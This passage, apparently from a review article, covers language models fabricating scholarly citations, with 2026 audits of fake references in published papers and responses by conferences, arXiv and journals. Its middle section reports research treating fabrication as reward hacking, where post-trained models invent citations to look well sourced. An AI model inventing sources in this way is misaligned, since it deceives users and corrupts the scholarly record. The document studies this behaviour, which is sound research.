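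Hardly any two rows share both a task and a definition, so sorting them by date would not show a trend. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, but their results are mixed. In Naser's test, OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's small model got worse. In Topaz and colleagues' test, the five models from 2026 did better than the full set of 26, but the full set includes many small models.

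None of these tests covers the leading models of autumn 2026. *NitiBench+* (2026) does, but it concerns Thai law, not scholarly references. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections of law it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of theirs.

These rates are very low, but the task is easier in one respect, because sections of a law are usually numbered in order and a guessed section number is far more likely to exist than a guessed article title. The results make it plausible that the same models also invent fewer scholarly references, but they don't show how many fewer.

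### Why models fabricate citations

Walters and Wilder guessed that ChatGPT fails to recognise bibliographic data. If so, it might treat a reference like ordinary prose, which can be worded in many ways, even though only one set of details is correct. Some later errors fit this idea, such as ChatGPT-5 blending the titles of similar studies and many models inventing co-authors. But a model that recognised a reference and could not reproduce its details might also make the same mistakes.

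Gaps in what a model has learned clearly contribute to fabrication. Linardon and colleagues found more fabricated references on less-studied disorders, and Naser found a fabrication rate of 50.1% in structural engineering but only 26.6% in AI research, which is much better represented online. These gaps explain why a model can't give the right reference, but not why it gives a false one instead of none.

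According to Naboulsi's summary, Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers train and test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess. With a 5% chance of being right, it would score 0.05 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

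A model can decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, but only two of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined in 3% of cases or more.

In November 2026, Naboulsi tested the related idea that fake citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. Developers train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give answers people prefer. If post-training rewards the appearance of good sourcing, post-trained models should fabricate more when users ask for sources.

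Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to three base models and nine post-trained versions of them, with and without a request for at least two citations. Naboulsi measured the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, so the results are not comparable with Walters and Wilder's rates.

| Models | No request for citations | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
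| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers do not explain this difference, because asking the post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning citations raised fabrication much less. The difference was 33.5 points in Naboulsi's originally planned analysis, before a correction to how an automated judge checked the citations.

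The result for base models is less certain. They often gave no citations, so their low fabrication rate does not show that they cite accurately. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference fell to 41.5 points, and the one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking possibly explains the increase in fabrication, but that this is not proven. In support, a simple scoring program based only on surface features of citations rated post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, almost entirely because they contained more citations. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure but real works, and it did not. Most of the increase also appeared in the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. The models may instead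 be following the instruction to supply two citations, whether or not they know any. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

Models that were asked to explain a topic and told not to cite anything gave no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser also concluded from this that requests for citations cause fabrication, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction not to cite.

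Training with search tools may have increased the number of fake references. *RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from the same developers on research mathematics, without internet access. DeepSeek's newer model mentioned 57.8 references per response, up from 4.9, and the number of fake ones rose from 0.5 to 11.6. The share of references that were fake rose in only two of the four pairs of models, but the number of fakes per response rose in all four.

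Son and colleagues suspect that newer models learned to cite while they had search tools and still do it without them, though they did not test this. If they are right, a model's accuracy with search is a poor guide to the accuracy of the references it gives without search.

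## Invented references in published papers, and how the study is used in 2026

Walters and Wilder warned journals only briefly, saying that editors and publishers may want to keep fabricated citations out of the scholarly literature. They also cited a prediction by Orduña-Malea and Cabezas-Clavijo that the final versions of published articles were unlikely to contain such citations, but that preprints, which authors post online before peer review, were more likely to. Walters and Wilder had no evidence of their own on this, because all their citations came straight from ChatGPT.

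Two large audits from 2026 show that fabricated citations appear in published articles and that peer review removes few of them, so the reassuring half of the prediction was wrong.

### Two audits, two totals

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of 2,471,758 papers, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

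Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers was affected in 2023. The prediction that Walters and Wilder repeated that year was therefore nearly right at the time.

The second audit produced a much larger total. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three preprint collections. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search, so they measured how many failed before ChatGPT and counted only the increase since then as hallucinated. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued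 to the end of the year.

| Collection | Contents | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

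Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in published articles. The other part of the prediction, that preprints would be worse, is clearly true for SSRN, less clearly for arXiv, and false for bioRxiv, the preprint collection closest in subject to PubMed Central.

Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. On arXiv, manuscripts rejected in moderation had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of accepted ones, but 78.8% of the non-existent citations still got through.

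The two audits' results differ even for PubMed Central. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled there have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the *Lancet* audit's figure for the end of 2025.

Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, using software that compared the article the identifier belonged to with the one described in the reference. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so it entered the audit only if its reference carried another article's identifier. The team left out about 28 million references without identifiers, and invented ones are likely to be concentrated there.

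The *Lancet* audit's software also checked each mismatch it flagged by applying several filters and then searching PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited title. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports a precision of 91%, meaning about nine in ten of the references the software classed as fabricated really were. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed, so its count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum.

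The larger figure is an estimate, and an editor can't use it to identify which references are false. It depends on the assumption that ordinary matching failures stayed at their earlier level. If databases had not yet indexed some of the newest papers, for example, real references to those papers could add to the increase. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless consider their total conservative, because they tolerated spelling differences and looked only for false titles.

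Both audits found fabricated references spread across many papers, with only a few in each. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. An editor who looks for obviously bad reference lists will therefore miss most cases. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview for a Chinese newspaper, Topaz said the project began after a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary Topaz was polishing. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but the journal's editor questioned it.

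In one of the worst cases, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, which matters because clinical guidelines draw on reviews. Topaz's team did not measure harm to patients.

The larger audit is also relevant to Joel Blechinger's suspicion that fabricated citations credit scholars who are already well known. When Zhao and colleagues could match the named authors to real people, those people had 58.3% more citations than the researchers who wrote comparable real references.

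### What caused the increase

Neither audit proves that language models wrote the false references. Topaz's team lists paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. They found two authors whose 11 joint papers in one surgical journal in 2025 contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated fashionable subjects. This pattern suggests a paper mill, but one that could also have used a chatbot.

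The timing suggests a link to ChatGPT, but the match is inexact. The *Lancet* audit found the sharpest increase from mid-2024, and attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the 100 to 200 days that a paper takes to reach publication. That would put the first affected papers in 2023, so some of the delay must come from gradual adoption or from later tools. Zhao and colleagues, who also see the steepest growth from mid-2024, suggest AI search and research assistants that find and add references automatically as a possible cause.

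They also have more direct evidence that across arXiv's subfields, the rate of hallucinated references rises with the estimated use of language models in writing (a correlation of 0.44). Papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references. Language models are therefore a very likely cause of much of the increase, though authors who use them more may also be less careful in other ways.

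In a smaller study, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four computing conferences. They ran an automated search that used no AI, then checked by hand. They found no "mysterious" citations in 2021, but 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers included a disclosure that it was used for citations.

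Bienz and colleagues still say they cannot prove where any one citation came from. For instance, an author may have copied a false reference from Google Scholar, which includes some works that do not exist. Careless copying is common. In a survey of 97 researchers cited by Tay, 41.5% said they pasted in reference data without checking it.

Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented citations to disappear as models improve, because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. In the orthopaedic test of the same model, 7.13% of its references were fabricated, so Bienz and colleagues' attempts were probably too few or too easy.

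### Conferences, publishers and arXiv

AI researchers were among the first to find invented references in their own proceedings. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, reported at least 100 confirmed hallucinated citations. Fortune (2026) reported at least 53 affected papers, and The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reported 51. Either figure is about 1% of the accepted papers, all of which had passed peer review.

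The number of papers with invented references was also rising quickly in research on language. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe counted 20 such papers at three conference series in 2024 and 275 in 2025. More than half of the 275 came from one conference, EMNLP.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) made hallucinated references a breach of its code of ethics and screened every submission for 2026. Its software extracted the references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) admits that the software had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again by hand. At least three people looked at each affected paper before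 the organisers rejected it without a decision based on peer review (a "desk rejection"). Authors could appeal.

ICLR reports 779 desk rejections among 19,525 submissions. This total covers all rule violations, so it is not a count of papers with hallucinated references.

The Association for Computational Linguistics rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited works that do not exist. It identified the papers while preparing their final versions. Software flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed each case. The affected authors have to go through the normal resubmission process.

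arXiv, which does not run peer review, punishes authors directly. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media lists hallucinated references among Dietterich's examples, along with a chatbot's leftover comments. Dietterich made the announcement on X, and Tay noted in June that arXiv had not put it on a formal page of its own site.

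arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more detail to CERN Courier (2026) in July. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, though arXiv will require some of them to submit peer-reviewed work first, typically three times. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but it would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of a collaboration posted a bad paper. Sigurðsson describes all this as enforcing existing rules. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

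ACL's rule is simpler to apply than arXiv's. ACL rejects a paper with a non-existent reference "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so it does not need to establish where the reference came from. arXiv penalizes authors for failing to check a model's output, and an author could reply that the reference came from Google Scholar.

Journals have been slower to correct published papers. When Topaz's team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works. Tay describes one exception, a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

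Topaz's team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen older articles. Topaz told 林 that the technology for automatic checks exists, and that the main obstacles are cost and changing established procedures. Screening older articles is harder, because no institution wants to take responsibility for millions of old papers.

### Citation checkers and the 2023 data

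False positives like ICLR's are typical of citation checkers, programs that compare references with bibliographic databases. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through one checker. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. The usual causes were missing DOIs and papers with several versions.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for comparing reference checkers, with 2,526 references to computing papers. They made most of the false references by altering real ones. To include errors they had not made themselves, they added citations from Walters and Wilder, who had published all their data in 2023.

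They kept only journal articles, because the databases behind most checkers cover books, chapters and websites poorly. They also left out 34 real articles cited with errors only in the year, volume or pages, because their classification had no category for these. They labelled 172 of the remaining 341 citations valid and 169 hallucinated.

Kim and colleagues call a citation to a real article a hallucination if it gives the wrong journal, title or authors, whereas Walters and Wilder called a wrong journal an error. The last column of the table gives the results for Kim and colleagues' own checker, bibtex-updater, which follows fixed rules and does not use a language model.

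| Citation | Number | Label in 2023 | Label in HALLMARK | Flagged by bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented article | 139 | Fabricated | Hallucinated | 139 |
| Real article, wrong title | 13 | Real, with an error | Hallucinated | 10 |
| Real article, wrong authors | 12 | Real, with an error | Hallucinated | 3 |
| Real article, wrong journal | 5 | Real, with an error | Hallucinated | 5 |
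| Real article, no substantive error | 172 | Real | Valid | 13 |

The checker caught 99.0% of the GPT-3.5 citations that were hallucinated by HALLMARK's definition, but only 84.1% of those from GPT-4. Kim and colleagues explain that GPT-4 invented fewer works and made subtler mistakes, mostly attaching the wrong authors to real papers. The checker often found the real paper by its title and accepted the citation without checking the authors.

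Under the 2023 definition, this difference between the models disappears. All 12 citations that the checker missed were to real articles, so it caught every fabricated citation from both models. But its false positive rate rises from 7.6% (13 of 172 valid citations) under HALLMARK's definition to 15.3% (31 of 202 citations to real articles). An editor who wants to find invented works could therefore judge the same checker differently from one who wants accurate references. Kim and colleagues found that the definition can also change which checker ranks first, and they call on researchers to agree on a single definition.

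Conferences do not yet share a definition of an invented reference. ICLR acted on references to works that do not exist and on references with "egregiously incorrect" details, while ACL refers only to non-existent literature. Bienz and colleagues count a reference with a reworded title as mysterious even if the authors and location point to a real paper. The 2023 study might have treated such a reference as a near-match.

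Kim and colleagues also gave the 341 citations to four language models without search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 96.1% of the invented articles and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 34.5%. Qwen3-235B recognised them all but also flagged 86% of the valid citations, so its answers were almost useless. GPT-5.1 did best when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool, catching 97.5% of the hallucinated citations with a false positive rate of 4.5%.

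Half of the test citations are false, so these results make checkers look more useful than they would be to a journal. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are hallucinated. At that rate, a checker as accurate as bibtex-updater was on this set would raise about 30 false alarms for every hallucinated reference it found. It would flag about four references in a paper with 50 sound ones. This is why Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, and why ICLR needed so many people.

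The test set is also getting old, since its errors come from two models in April 2023. If newer models continue the shift from invented works to wrong details about real ones, a checker that did well on these citations could do worse on current ones.

### How 2026 papers quote the study

Kim and colleagues give the study's two main percentages correctly. But they describe the 341 citations as 172 valid and 169 hallucinated, "hand-verified" by Walters and Wilder, which could suggest that 169 was the 2023 study's own count. Walters and Wilder judged 139 to be fabricated, and the other 30 come from the broader definition.

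Zhao and colleagues cite the study as one of five sources for the statement that models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the citations they wrote in experiments from 2023 to 2025. Walters and Wilder found a rate of 18% for GPT-4, which is only 1.9 percentage points below that range, but the range therefore omits the lowest rate, which was also one of the earliest.

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues treat the experimental rates as a likely upper limit for published papers, because authors catch some of a model's false references and find many of their references without a model. The 55% for GPT-3.5 is the share of false references among those ChatGPT wrote, so it is a poor guide to the share in journals.

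Walters and Wilder list six earlier counts of fabricated citations, so their study did not begin this line of research. It is also the wrong source for the claim that fabricated citations attach real authors to false titles, because they did not report whether the people named in those citations existed. Topaz's team described this pattern, and Zhao and colleagues measured something close to it. They found that the authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in other references to match a known researcher.

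Journal names in the 2023 data were usually real, but roughly three of the 139 fabricated articles named a journal that does not exist.

Walters and Wilder themselves overstate one finding. They write that links from both models are "more likely to be found within the fabricated citations", but their figures show this only for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave links for 8% of fabricated works and 8% of real ones, so a link in a GPT-4 citation didn't indicate that the citation was fabricated.
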